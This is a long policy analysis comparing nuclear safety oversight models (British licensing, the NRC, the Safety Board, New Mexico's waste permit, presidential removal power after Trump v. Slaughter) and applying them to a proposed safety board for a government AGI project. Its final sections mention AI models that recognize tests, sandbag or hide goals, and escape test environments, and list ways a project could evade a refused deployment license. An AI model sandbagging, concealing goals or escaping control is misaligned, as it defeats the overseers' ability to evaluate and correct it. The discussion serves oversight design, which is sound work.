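The civilian regulator, ONR, licenses seven defense sites, most of which build or maintain submarines or their reactors (ONR, *Regulation of Great Britain’s Defence Nuclear Programme*). The naval base on the Clyde in Scotland, where the Navy loads warheads onto submarines, has no license. The defense regulator leads on nuclear safety there, though ONR enforces general health and safety law and radiation rules. As a Crown body, the ministry can't be prosecuted for breaking those laws, only censured (ONR). A 2024 memorandum sets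 out how ONR and the ministry divide their responsibilities.

British licensing has not fixed unsafe buildings quickly. ONR kept Aldermaston under "enhanced regulatory attention" from 2013 until March 2025 because its facilities were aging and AWE was late in building replacements (ONR's *Nuclear site returns to routine regulatory attention after safety improvements*, 2025). A regulator can forbid the use of an old building, but it can't design or pay for a new one. During that period, ONR chose to inspect the site more closely rather than shut it down.

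Britain is the best evidence against the claim that a civilian body can't license weapons work. It has kept a nuclear-armed submarine at sea throughout nearly three decades of such licensing. The comparison is imperfect because the American weapons complex is much larger and more dispersed, and because British licensing has no trial-like hearings of the kind that worried the Safety Board. Britain's experience suggests that much of the Board's argument was really about American licensing procedure, which Congress could change for secret facilities.

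### Yucca Mountain and the mixed-oxide plant

In the United States, the exceptions in section 202 and later laws already required the NRC to license a few of the Energy Department's own facilities. The NRC issued the department its first such license in March 1999, weeks after Richardson rejected wider regulation. The license allowed the department to store Three Mile Island's damaged fuel in Idaho.

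In a much larger case, the department wanted to bury used fuel from power plants at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, along with waste from the weapons program and used fuel from warships, whose design is secret. In June 2008 it applied to the NRC for permission to build the site. Two years later, under President Obama, it tried to withdraw the application, but an NRC licensing board refused to let it. The NRC then suspended the case for lack of money until a federal appeals court in 2013 ordered it to resume work.

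The NRC's staff finished their safety review of Yucca Mountain in January 2015. They found that the proposal met most of the NRC's requirements but recommended against authorizing construction, because the Department of Energy had not secured the land and water rights. Congress had stopped funding the project, and it stalled before the commissioners could rule. The NRC showed that it could review a huge government project with a secret component. But the project stalled for political reasons, so the case doesn't show whether the NRC could have refused it on safety grounds.

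The mixed-oxide plant at Savannah River was more closely tied to the weapons program. The Department of Energy planned to mix surplus plutonium from warheads with uranium and sell the result as fuel for commercial reactors. According to GAO, the department originally supported NRC licensing but changed its mind in early 1998, and the NRC's chairman said publicly that the agency's role had become uncertain. Congress required an NRC license that autumn.

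The NRC authorized construction in March 2005, and work began in 2007. The expected cost rose from about $5 billion to about $17 billion, and the department canceled the project in October 2018, before the NRC had issued an operating license. GAO had blamed the overruns partly on the NNSA for approving a budget before the design was complete.

The NNSA is now converting the unfinished building into a factory for plutonium pits. The NRC has no authority over the new project because the factory will make parts for warheads. The building therefore left the licensing system, even though the site and the plutonium hazard are much the same as before.

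### New Mexico's permit for the waste repository

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant holds waste from the weapons program, such as contaminated gloves, tools and lab coats, half a mile underground in a salt formation in southeastern New Mexico. It is the country's only repository of its kind. Two outside bodies have binding power over it. The EPA has to certify that the repository will contain its radioactive waste for 10,000 years, and it reviews the certification every five years. New Mexico issues a separate permit because much of the waste also contains hazardous chemicals.

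A state normally can't regulate a federal agency. But the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a 1976 law on hazardous waste, requires federal agencies to follow state waste rules and get state permits, as a private company would. The Energy Department long maintained that the Atomic Energy Act exempted its weapons plants from the law. A federal court in Tennessee rejected that view in 1984. GAO writes that until this lawsuit, the department and its predecessors "paid little attention" to the environmental effects of their work. In 1992 Congress made clear that states could also fine federal agencies.

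Federal nuclear law covers plutonium itself, and the waste law doesn't give a state control of it. But if a drum contains both plutonium and a toxic solvent, the state's rules on the solvent effectively govern the drum.

The president may exempt a federal facility from one of these requirements if doing so is in the "paramount interest of the United States". Each exemption lasts at most a year, but the president can renew it. He must report all exemptions to Congress every January. A lack of money does not justify an exemption unless he asked Congress for the money and it refused.

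President Clinton used this power in 1995 for a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, after workers sued over the burning of toxic waste there. He exempted the base only from rules that would force it to reveal classified information to unauthorized people, and the other waste rules continued to apply. His decision shows that the government can protect a secret without exempting the whole site from regulation.

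New Mexico has used its authority before. In February 2014 a drum from Los Alamos burst inside the repository and released radiation, and the department closed the repository for almost three years. The state proposed $54 million in fines for violations at the two sites. It later settled for about $74 million in federal spending on roads, water systems and other projects.

The current dispute also concerns drums from Los Alamos. ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026) reports that the state's environment department moved on December 4, 2026, to revoke the repository's hazardous waste permit because, in its view, the federal government had neglected about 2,600 deteriorating drums at the laboratory. Wildfires threatened Los Alamos in 2000 and came within miles of the drums in 2011. The federal government missed a 2014 deadline to ship them to the repository.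 James Kenney, the state's environment secretary, said he had negotiated with the federal government for much of 2026 without reaching a settlement.

The state also issued an endangerment order, which Kenney called one of its most serious enforcement actions. The order requires a full inventory of the waste at Los Alamos and its removal by December 31, 2031. The federal government could be fined $5,000 a day if it doesn't comply.

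The Energy Department did not immediately respond to ABC News. Federal officials had said earlier that the drums were protected. In late November, a laboratory contractor announced that it had made a record 89 shipments of old waste in the year to September, more than twice as many as the year before.

Knowles (2026), in *NMED aims to leverage nation’s only plutonium repository permit*, describes the planned revocation as temporary and part of a larger rewrite of the permit. The repository will stay open while the state drafts a new permit and holds public hearings. Kenney said every part of the permit would be open to revision.

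The state has more legal power than it can easily use. If it closed the repository, the drums it wants removed from Los Alamos would have nowhere to go. The daily fine would total only about $1.8 million a year, a small sum in a cleanup program that costs billions. The threat of closure may still work, because sites in other states also depend on the repository, and most of its shipments have come from Idaho. The department would have to explain the delay to those states as well.

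### How far secrecy is an obstacle

Secrecy keeps much more from the public than from a regulator. The NRC grants its own staff security clearances, and it licenses two private plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, that make fuel for the Navy's reactors. In March 2006 about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the Tennessee plant and could have started a chain reaction. The NRC investigated and required improvements. But it was withholding documents about both plants at the time, and the public learned of the leak only in 2007.

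So neighbors may have to trust a regulator whose evidence they can't see. That is a loss, because outsiders such as the scientists in the emergency cooling dispute have sometimes noticed problems a regulator missed or preferred to ignore. A secret program needs other ways to expose a weak regulator, such as congressional staff with clearances or a second group of experts.

Specialized knowledge is a better reason to leave some decisions inside the program. Few people outside it know how a warhead might detonate by accident, and both Ahearne's committee and the British government left that subject to insiders. But civilian regulators already know how to evaluate a building's fire protection, ventilation or earthquake resistance.

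Urgency also sometimes justifies an exemption, but the exemption need not be permanent. Under the waste law, a president has to renew each exemption every year and report it to Congress, whereas the weapons plants' exemption from NRC licensing has no end date.

Even where outsiders have binding power, it applies to particular buildings, materials and waste. ONR can close an unsafe workshop at Aldermaston but can't decide how many warheads Britain needs or approve their design. New Mexico can set conditions for storing and burying waste from Los Alamos, but it can't decide whether the laboratory makes plutonium pits. Its control of waste might still slow pit production, because making pits produces new waste for the same repository. If the repository stayed closed for long enough, Los Alamos would run out of room to store that waste.

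## Can a safety body hold out against a president?

President Trump can't dismiss New Mexico's environment secretary, who works for the state's governor. Federal safety officials have much less protection. Congress tried to limit the president's control over some of them by giving them fixed terms and allowing their removal only for cause, and the Supreme Court accepted this for ninety years. In June 2026 the Court struck down the for-cause requirement at one agency, for reasons that apply to most of the others.

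### The ruling on dismissals

The case began in March 2025, when Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By law, a president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two, sued.

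Lower courts sided with her because of *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 decision against President Franklin Roosevelt, who had also fired an FTC commissioner without giving a cause. The Court reasoned that the FTC mostly helped Congress and the courts, so its members held none of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts began with Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. A president can't enforce every law alone, so officials do it for him. Roberts argued that unless the president can fire those officials, voters can't hold him responsible for what the officials do.

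Roberts then found that the FTC uses executive power in three ways. It writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues in federal court. He wrote that an agency is exercising executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", when it carries out a law "against private parties".

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress had given these agencies so much power only because a president could not control them. She listed the NRC among the bodies the ruling would probably change. She also warned that other safeguards would now fail, because a president could defeat a rule requiring members from both parties by firing every member from the opposing party. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, shared part of her worry and asked whether Congress would have delegated so much power had it known that presidents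 would "come to control" the agencies.

The same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Trump had tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office, which she denies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that five justices upheld her for-cause protection and held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing, and that a court could keep her in office while she sued. The majority made the exception because it saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to the national banks that the founding generation had set up outside the president's full control. The law firm DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) cautions that this was an interim ruling, and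 that Trump may try again to remove Cook if he follows the proper procedure.

Roberts left open whether Congress may protect the judges of specialized tribunals such as the Tax Court from dismissal. He also did not define the limits of executive power or settle how far down the ranks a president's power to dismiss extends. Totenberg, in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure*, asked whether it covers people such as nuclear weapons specialists. A lawyer for a group that had supported Trump in the case replied that it covers the whole executive branch. If later courts agree, a president could dismiss a safety body's engineers as well as its leaders.

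### What the ruling means for nuclear safety bodies

The Court did not rule on the NRC. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School said the decision also does not expressly end protections at the commission that regulates the power grid. DLA Piper says only that the NRC commissioners' protections are vulnerable.

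The commissioners would probably lose, though. The 1974 Act protects them in the same words that the Court struck down for the FTC. They write binding rules, decide licensing cases in-house, and can fine a private company or close its plant. Commercial reactors date from the 1950s, so the NRC can't claim a founding-era predecessor as the Federal Reserve did. A president can therefore probably dismiss any NRC commissioner at will, but that is an inference from the Court's reasoning.

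An advisory board has a better argument for independence from the president. Roberts allowed that an agency with "no part of the executive power" might fall outside his rule, and wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work. The Safety Board can't regulate anyone, but it belongs to the executive branch and can demand evidence from the Energy Department. Sotomayor's list of threatened agencies also includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and can't regulate either. Congress might improve an advisory board's chances by making it report only to Congress, but the department might then cooperate with it even less.

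The law is also unsettled for a body that could stop only the government's own work. If Congress let a board close a building at Los Alamos, the board's lawyers could argue that its orders bind the Energy Department and so are not "against private parties". But private contractors run most of the department's plants, and an order to stop would bind them too. A president could also object that the board interferes with him more than the FTC ever did, because it would overrule his subordinates in his own program. For weapons work, he could add that the Constitution makes him commander in chief. No court has tested such an arrangement, but the reasoning in *Slaughter* suggests that the president would win.

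### Binding power without protected tenure

These rulings seem to let Congress either give a federal safety body the power to stop work or protect the body's members from dismissal, but not both.

This is probably right as a rough guide to agencies that regulate companies. A safety body might still resist presidential control in a few ways, though none is secure. A body with a founding-era precedent might keep its protection, but nuclear safety has no obvious one. Congress might give licensing decisions to a specialized court with protected judges, since Roberts made an exception for those courts. Sotomayor doubted that this exception makes sense, because Roberts also treats the decisions of executive tribunals as executive power. Presidents don't control state officials, but those officials can regulate federal work only where Congress lets them.

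Binding power is worth more than protection from dismissal. Congress gains little by giving up binding power to protect an advisory board, because the courts might strike down the protection anyway. Protection from dismissal also did nothing for the Safety Board when its members' terms ran out and the White House failed to replace them. A license requirement keeps some of its force even when the president can fire the people who grant licenses. Before a reactor can be licensed, someone still has to review the application, make the findings the law requires and sign the approval, and a court can examine what they did.

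Still, protected tenure mattered. Jody Freeman, a Harvard law professor quoted by Clark and colleagues, recalls that in Trump's first term the power grid's regulators resisted his efforts to favor coal. She strongly doubts that they would do so now. A commissioner who expects to be fired for rejecting a reactor of doubtful safety may approve it, or may reject it and be replaced by someone who will approve it. The replacement would need Senate confirmation, which takes time and draws attention but may not change the result.

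### The NRC since 2025

Trump fired NRC Commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, a year before the Court's ruling, when *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law. Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the agency under President Biden, said that Trump had given no cause. ProPublica reported that Hanson had spoken publicly about the importance of the agency's independence, and that no president had ever fired an NRC commissioner. The White House said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". That September, the commission's two remaining Democrats told a Senate committee that Trump might fire them at any time if they disagreed with him, including over safety rules.

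A February 2025 executive order from Trump had already required independent agencies, including the NRC, to send their draft rules to a White House office for review, as ordinary departments do. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a nonprofit that promotes nuclear energy, gives three reasons why earlier presidents had exempted agencies like the NRC. These agencies' rules require specialized knowledge, and mistakes could have serious consequences. Changing the rules with each election could disrupt critical infrastructure. The public also has to trust the results.

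Reports of direct pressure followed. E&E News reported in July 2025 that a member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team formerly led by Elon Musk, told the NRC's leaders that they would be expected to "rubber stamp" reactors already tested by the Energy or Defense Department. ProPublica later obtained records of a meeting in Idaho that summer, led by Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had entered government through DOGE. Cohen told Energy Department officials to assume that the NRC "is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do". In November the department made him its chief counsel for nuclear policy. He also sits on the committee steering the rewrite of the NRC's rules, so an official of the department that promotes nuclear power is helping to decide how the NRC will regulate it.

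Staff accounts are consistent with Cohen's remark. In *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho 2026), three current officials say that the agency makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction. An official working on the new rules told ProPublica that colleagues "think twice" before raising a problem that industry or the White House would dislike. Scott Morris, who was the NRC's second most senior career manager until May 2025, called the influence of political appointees in the agency's leadership dangerous. Morris voted for Trump twice and supports faster licensing.

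Most of these officials spoke anonymously, and the White House disputes part of the story. It told ProPublica it had sent "zero lawyers" to work on the NRC's rules, although NRC lawyers had learned in October 2025 that two would join them. The accounts describe pressure over rules and staffing, but they don't show that the NRC has licensed a reactor its reviewers considered unsafe. One licensing official admitted that the work was moving too fast to tell whether the agency was cutting needless procedures or real protection.

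NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May 2026 that 510 employees had left the agency in 16 months and only 59 had joined (Bloomberg Government, *US Nuclear Regulators Show Concern Over Staffing Impacts on Work*, 2026). Many of those who left were senior managers or technical experts. The NRC's lawyers withdrew from one licensing hearing because of "limited resources", which the presiding judge said had not happened in more than 20 years.

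The staff who remain have been rewriting almost everything the agency enforces. According to a letter to the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents were under revision. The letter expresses support for efficient regulation but also doubt about whether anyone has studied the combined effect of the changes. One specific concern is a July proposal to drop the ALARA principle for radiation doses, a principle the Energy Department has also been removing from its own rules. The letter also includes a request for the formal objections that NRC employees have filed.

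The NRC proposed its main overhaul of reactor licensing and oversight on September 11, 2026. That left 73 days to hear objections, answer them and adopt a final version before the November 23 deadline in Trump's order. The commissioners told a House subcommittee that they were on track, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee*. All five also agreed that the agency's independence was critical to the future of nuclear energy. A bill described in Patteson (2026), *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*, would limit independent reviews of new reactors.

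By late 2026, the NRC could still legally refuse a license, but its commissioners had good reason to think they could lose their jobs if they did so against the president's wishes.

### The case for presidential control

Supporters of these changes reply that nobody ever meant the NRC to be independent of elected government. Presidents have always chosen its commissioners and chairman, and Congress has always written its laws and set its budget. In 2024 a Democratic president signed the ADVANCE Act, which required the agency to stop limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. The White House told ProPublica that commissioners are presidential appointees and "can be fired just like any other appointee". *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January, defended the agency's autonomy while arguing that licensing must be faster because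 the country needs power.

In Roberts's constitutional version of this argument, voters can't remove unelected commissioners who stop the country from building reactors. He adds that protecting an agency from the president doesn't protect it from politics, because Congress then has more influence over it.

Much of this argument is persuasive. How much risk the public should accept in return for electricity is partly a political question, and engineers have no special right to answer it. A president who thinks the NRC has been too cautious can fairly ask it to change its rules, explain the change in public and defend it in court.

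The argument is weaker for decisions that apply those rules to a particular reactor, because a vote can't establish whether a cooling system will work. Nieh's phrase closely matches one in the principles of good regulation that the NRC adopted in 1991, where it means that regulators should listen openly to companies and the public, not that the White House may tell them what to conclude.

Accountability also requires voters to know who made a decision. If officials give instructions in private meetings and the White House denies involvement, voters can't easily blame the president for the outcome. They may also have to wait a long time to see that outcome, because a reactor licensed today could run for decades after the president leaves office.

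Trump also has a conflict of interest, because he has promised to deliver reactors that the NRC must judge. He wants to quadruple the country's nuclear output, partly to power AI data centers. In 1974 Congress gave promotion and regulation to different agencies, but both still reported to one president, and the NRC commissioners' job security helped keep the two duties apart. A president who can dismiss the commissioners at will has both duties, much as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

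### Empty seats

A president can weaken a commission by dismissing its members or by declining to fill its seats until it lacks a quorum. The effect of losing a quorum depends on the kind of power the commission holds.

| Power of the body | What it can't do without a quorum | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Issue formal advice | The work continues |
| To order running work to stop | Issue the order | The work continues |
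| To approve new work | Approve it | New work waits, unless someone else can approve it |
| To renew a permission that expires | Renew it | The work stops on the expiry date, unless the law extends the permission |

The first row describes the Safety Board today. The NRC combines the other three, because its staff can issue routine approvals without the commissioners and old licenses stay in force while a renewal is pending. Congress would have to close both gaps if it wanted the work to stop whenever the commission had no members.

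Trump has treated the two bodies very differently. At the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026), the chair noted that the Senate had confirmed two new NRC commissioners, Nieh and Douglas Weaver, in 2025 with votes from both parties. The Safety Board still had only one member. This is probably because a president who wants reactors needs a commission to approve them but doesn't need the Safety Board to run his weapons program. Two cases can't prove this, and the NRC also gets far more attention from Congress and industry, which may explain some of the difference.

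The same rule can cause harm. If new work needs a commission's approval, a president who dislikes nuclear power or a hostile Senate could block safe reactors by leaving the seats empty. Congress would have to decide whether the protection justifies that risk.

### Reactors that bypass the NRC

A president can also avoid a regulator by moving the work outside its jurisdiction. In May 2025 Trump told the Energy Department to use its exemption from NRC licensing for private companies that want to test new designs, and he hoped some of their reactors would start up by July 2026.

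ProPublica reports that each company in the program has a team inside the department to help it through the process. It also cites NPR's reporting that the department quietly rewrote the safety rules for these reactors and showed the new version to the companies before the public saw it. The companies had also seen drafts of Trump's nuclear orders and had a chance to suggest edits. The American Nuclear Society reports that the department's Idaho office approved the preliminary safety analysis of one participant, Oklo, in June 2026. Energy Secretary Chris Wright served on Oklo's board until he joined the government.

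There is a good technical argument for the program. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, which supports nuclear power, told ProPublica that the United States had lacked a way to build and test new reactors. In 1956, the advisers on the Fermi reactor also wanted test results. A small test reactor at a remote government site puts fewer people at risk than a power plant near a city, and the Energy Department's laboratories know how to run test reactors.

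But the department wants these projects to succeed and also decides whether they are safe, so a company that expects trouble at the NRC can now go first to a more sympathetic reviewer. The outcome then depends on how strictly the NRC reviews the commercial version. Under the NRC's October 2026 rule, that version must still meet the agency's own requirements, so on paper the review is more than a formality. In practice, a reviewer who doubts the department's analysis will have to challenge a reactor that is already running and that the president has praised.

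Three reactor developers, including Valar Atomics, sued to have state regulators oversee their reactors instead of the NRC. Lawyers following the case had expected the courts to dismiss the suit quickly, according to ProPublica, but Trump's appointees pushed for a settlement, and the career NRC lawyer on the case left the agency. In a settlement, the NRC could give up part of its authority without a vote in Congress.

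### What Congress, the courts and the states can still do

Congress can no longer rely on for-cause removal, but it still decides what a safety body may do and how it must do it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Congress could take back powers it has delegated, divide an agency, or set procedures the agency must follow before it acts. The Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of that kind.

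Voting rules may be the most useful of these, because a president can't satisfy them by firing people. No more than three of the NRC's five seats may go to one party, and three members make a quorum. Three commissioners are now Republicans, so Trump could dismiss both Democrats and still have a working commission. If Congress required four votes to approve a reactor, dismissing the two Democrats would block every approval until the Senate confirmed someone from outside the president's party. The four-vote rule should apply only to approvals, because requiring four votes to close a dangerous plant would make it harder to protect the public.

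A determined president could look for a nominal Democrat who agrees with him. The rule would also let two stubborn commissioners block a safe reactor. The Congressional Research Service warns that such procedures could make an agency slow or unable to act.

Senate consent matters more for a commission than for an office with a single head. A president can often name a temporary head of a department, but the law on acting officials generally doesn't let him name a temporary member of an independent commission. The Senate can therefore hold out for a qualified nominee. It can't stop the president from firing that person later, and a Senate controlled by his own party may not want to hold out.

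Congress could also forbid federal spending on a facility until the safety body has approved it, which would bind the Energy Department's managers regardless of who sat on the commission. Congress already uses a spending ban for the opposite purpose, barring federal money for NRC licensing of the department's defense facilities. Spending bans work well against government projects because these have few other sources of funds, but many bans expire with the annual budget law that contains them.

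The president can veto any change to permanent law. Gorsuch pointed out that presidents will rarely agree to give up power over the agencies, so Congress may need two-thirds of both houses to take it back. Congress can much more easily write protections against presidential control into the law that creates a new body, when the president wants the program and has to bargain for it.

Courts can still enforce the Atomic Energy Act against commissioners who do what the president wants. If the NRC licensed a reactor without finding that it gave the public adequate protection, people living nearby could sue and a court could cancel the license. But judges have been more willing to enforce procedures, as in *Calvert Cliffs*, than to question technical judgments. Lawsuits are also slow. Slaughter won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court kept her out of office while it considered the case,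 and she lost fifteen months after her dismissal. If a plant were secret, few people outside the government would know enough to sue.

State regulators have the most secure position, since a president can't fire them or leave their offices empty. Most states already license radioactive materials used in places such as hospitals and universities. Indiana became the 41st to take over this licensing from the NRC in September 2026, according to Newsroom America. The states' agreements with the NRC don't cover power reactors. The companies suing the NRC presumably want state regulation because they expect it to be easier on them, and a state that hopes to attract a reactor factory might be a weaker regulator than the NRC.

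New Mexico's authority over the waste repository is stronger because the federal government can't easily move the waste elsewhere. Trump could temporarily suspend some of the state's rules, but he would need Congress to change the law to end its authority permanently.

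## Which model could stop a government AGI project?

A president who wanted the government to build AGI would probably need a lot of money from Congress, so Congress could insist on a safety body before the work began. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether that is wise. Her main proposal for making such a project safer is a board with the power to say no.

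### A board with binding power

Hastings-Woodhouse bases her proposed board's membership rules on those of the Safety Board. The president would appoint civilian experts, the Senate would confirm them, and each party's seats could be limited. Unlike the Safety Board, which only advises, the new board would have power under an act of Congress to approve or forbid the training of each large model that used a new level of computing power. It would also control internal deployment, which means using a model inside the project that built it, before or without public release.

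The project would have to stop before the main training run, after it, before internal deployment, and before giving the model access to more data, computers or systems. At each checkpoint, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe for a particular use. If they couldn't make the case, the project would go no further. The burden of proof would fall on the project, as it does on a company applying for a reactor license.

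A simple majority could settle reversible matters, such as a new testing method. Deploying a new model internally, or restarting training after a pause, would take a supermajority, which in practice means four votes on a five-member board. The law should require those four votes even when seats are vacant, so that a president would gain nothing by dismissing opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote nine months before the *Slaughter* ruling, which made such dismissals much easier.

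She also wants a way to stop work within minutes. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member might have to justify the halt within an hour, and if the threat seemed credible, the question would reach the board a few hours later. Toyota similarly lets anyone on a production line stop it. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

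### The objections to a veto

The objection likely to matter most in Washington is that a rival could build AGI while the board deliberated. Hastings-Woodhouse agrees that the United States must stop autocratic states from using powerful AI to dominate the world. But an uncontrolled model would be dangerous whoever built it, so the value of speed depends on how risky the model is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a three-month delay would raise the chance of losing the race by 4 percentage points, and that losing the race would do half as much harm as losing control of the model. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing control by more than 2 percentage points. It can only do that if people use the three months to learn or fix something.

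Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to judge technical safety and leave competition with rivals to the rest of the government. The board would estimate the benefits of waiting, and others in the government would estimate the harms. She concedes that the two can't be fully separated, because members who fear falling behind may accept more risk without noticing. And if the board ignores the race completely, nobody with a vote on the model weighs the benefits of waiting against the harms.

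In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is some evidence that many people in the industry, and not only outsiders, want to be able to slow down. It doesn't answer the race objection, because an American board could slow only the American project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate project at an Energy Department laboratory to develop ways of checking whether other countries are keeping an agreement to slow down.

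Another objection is that a few unelected experts would have too much power. If approval required four votes, two members of a five-member board could block a program that the president and Congress both wanted. Restricting the board to technical safety would help a little, because the board could refuse to let the project use a model but could not use the model itself. The people running the project would have much more dangerous powers, and without a board fewer people could check them.

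A staff member could also misuse the emergency halt to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for any pause longer than an hour. She considers letting staff only request a pause, but worries that some dangers might develop too fast for a review. That protection seems worth losing an hour of computing to a false alarm.

### How AI differs from nuclear work

AI has no agreed measure of safety. Reactor designers have to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as the NRC found at Davis-Besse, but they give designers and regulators a specific number to argue about. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, points out that nuclear facilities have hazard categories with required safeguards for each, while AI has "no common measuring stick". It calls for federal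 agencies to publish a scale of AI hazards within six months. A project could use the scale to find out which safeguards it needs, though somebody would still have to work out where a new model belongs on it.

Unlike a reactor's pressure vessel, an AI model may also recognize that it is being tested and change its behavior. It may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, or hide its goals.

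Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A critic could fairly call this a ban, since the board would demand proof that nobody can supply. In practice the board would have to decide how much evidence is enough, as the NRC does with "reasonable assurance", but with far less experience to draw on.

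The hazards also begin before release. A new power reactor is fairly harmless until its owner loads the fuel, so the NRC can make its last checks just before then. But thieves could steal an AI model as soon as it exists, its developers could misuse it, and a sufficiently capable one might escape human control during training. Representative Sara Jacobs complained in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In a September letter to Senate leaders, posted by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups accused companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and called for more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment. A secret government project might never release anything,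 so a rule that applied only at release might never apply to it.

Software is also easy to copy. A project could copy a forbidden model to a different government data center in hours or days, whereas nobody could quickly move a reactor closed by the NRC to another agency. Copying also helps a safety body, because the project can store a stopped model and restart it later. Los Alamos needed more than a year to resume its plutonium work after the 2013 pause. A mistaken refusal should therefore be easier to reverse in an AI project, although the lost time might still matter a great deal.

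Experts are scarce, and a national project might hire or conscript many of the best. Machine learning experts also don't necessarily understand the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. She would look for board members at independent research groups, in defense testing agencies and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a requirement to test models before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so the office would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model.

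Models can also change a great deal within months. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's o1 scored 2 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, and its successor o3 scored 25 percent months later. If progress became twice as fast, models would change as much during a six-month review as they used to during a one-year review. The Safety Board's ordinary procedure can take about a year and a half.

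Outside evaluators often depend on the developer's cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned METR, an independent research group, to evaluate their models, but as a private group it has no legal power to demand their data. The letter posted by ARI includes a similar complaint that the companies decide how far their voluntary promises of openness extend. A government project could decline to invite an outside evaluator.

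### A disputed deployment

Suppose a government project has just trained a new model, and its director wants to use it immediately to write code and run experiments for the next one. The model scored low on tests of dangerous abilities, but its records suggest that it recognized some of the tests. The safety staff object to using it yet and want two months to find out whether it scored low on purpose. Intelligence officials think a rival is three months behind.

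Under self-regulation, as at the AEC, the director or a few senior officials would decide, perhaps the same afternoon. They could see all the project's evidence, but they would also control the computers and people needed for more tests, just as the AEC's reactor developers controlled the money for research on emergency cooling. They might well compromise, as with the Fermi permit, by letting the work proceed while the staff finished their tests. That compromise is much worse here because the Fermi permit allowed only construction, whereas the AI model would already be working. The director could also reverse any refusal to let the work proceed. The staff could complain to Congress only if secrecy rules let them.

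If Congress had copied the Safety Board, the project would still make the decision. The board might not see the test records, because managers could call them pre-decisional. If it did see them, it would have to send a draft recommendation, wait 30 days, and then give the project 45 days from publication to answer. The model could run for 75 days before the project had to reply, which is longer than the tests would take. The board could instead warn the president of an imminent threat, but the president would have no deadline to respond. A phone call from a well-respected board might persuade the director to wait, though the director could still reject its advice.

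A licensing commission would keep the model switched off until the project had shown that the low scores were genuine. It would judge this from the project's evidence and, if it had enough computers and staff, from its own tests. Timing would be the main difficulty, because the NRC's new limit for a reactor application is 18 months, and the rival would be far ahead by then. An AI commission would need to decide in weeks, and the model would stay off if the commission couldn't.

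The project could get around a refused license in several ways. It could keep using the model and describe the work as testing, since a good test of a research assistant looks a lot like research. It could copy the model to a military agency, if Congress had written an exemption like the one for military reactors. It could also improve an older, approved model in small steps until it matched the forbidden one. Hastings-Woodhouse's extra checkpoints for new uses and permissions would make some of this harder. If these options failed, the president could try to replace the commissioners.

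Under the Naval Reactors model, a technical authority inside the project would make the decision within days and would know more than any outside commission. The project couldn't run the model without the authority's consent, because the authority would control the computers, the operators and the model's permissions. But if the person in charge of the authority also had to deliver AGI, the safety staff would be appealing to the official who wanted the model in use. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, is a better precedent on this point because it keeps those two jobs separate.

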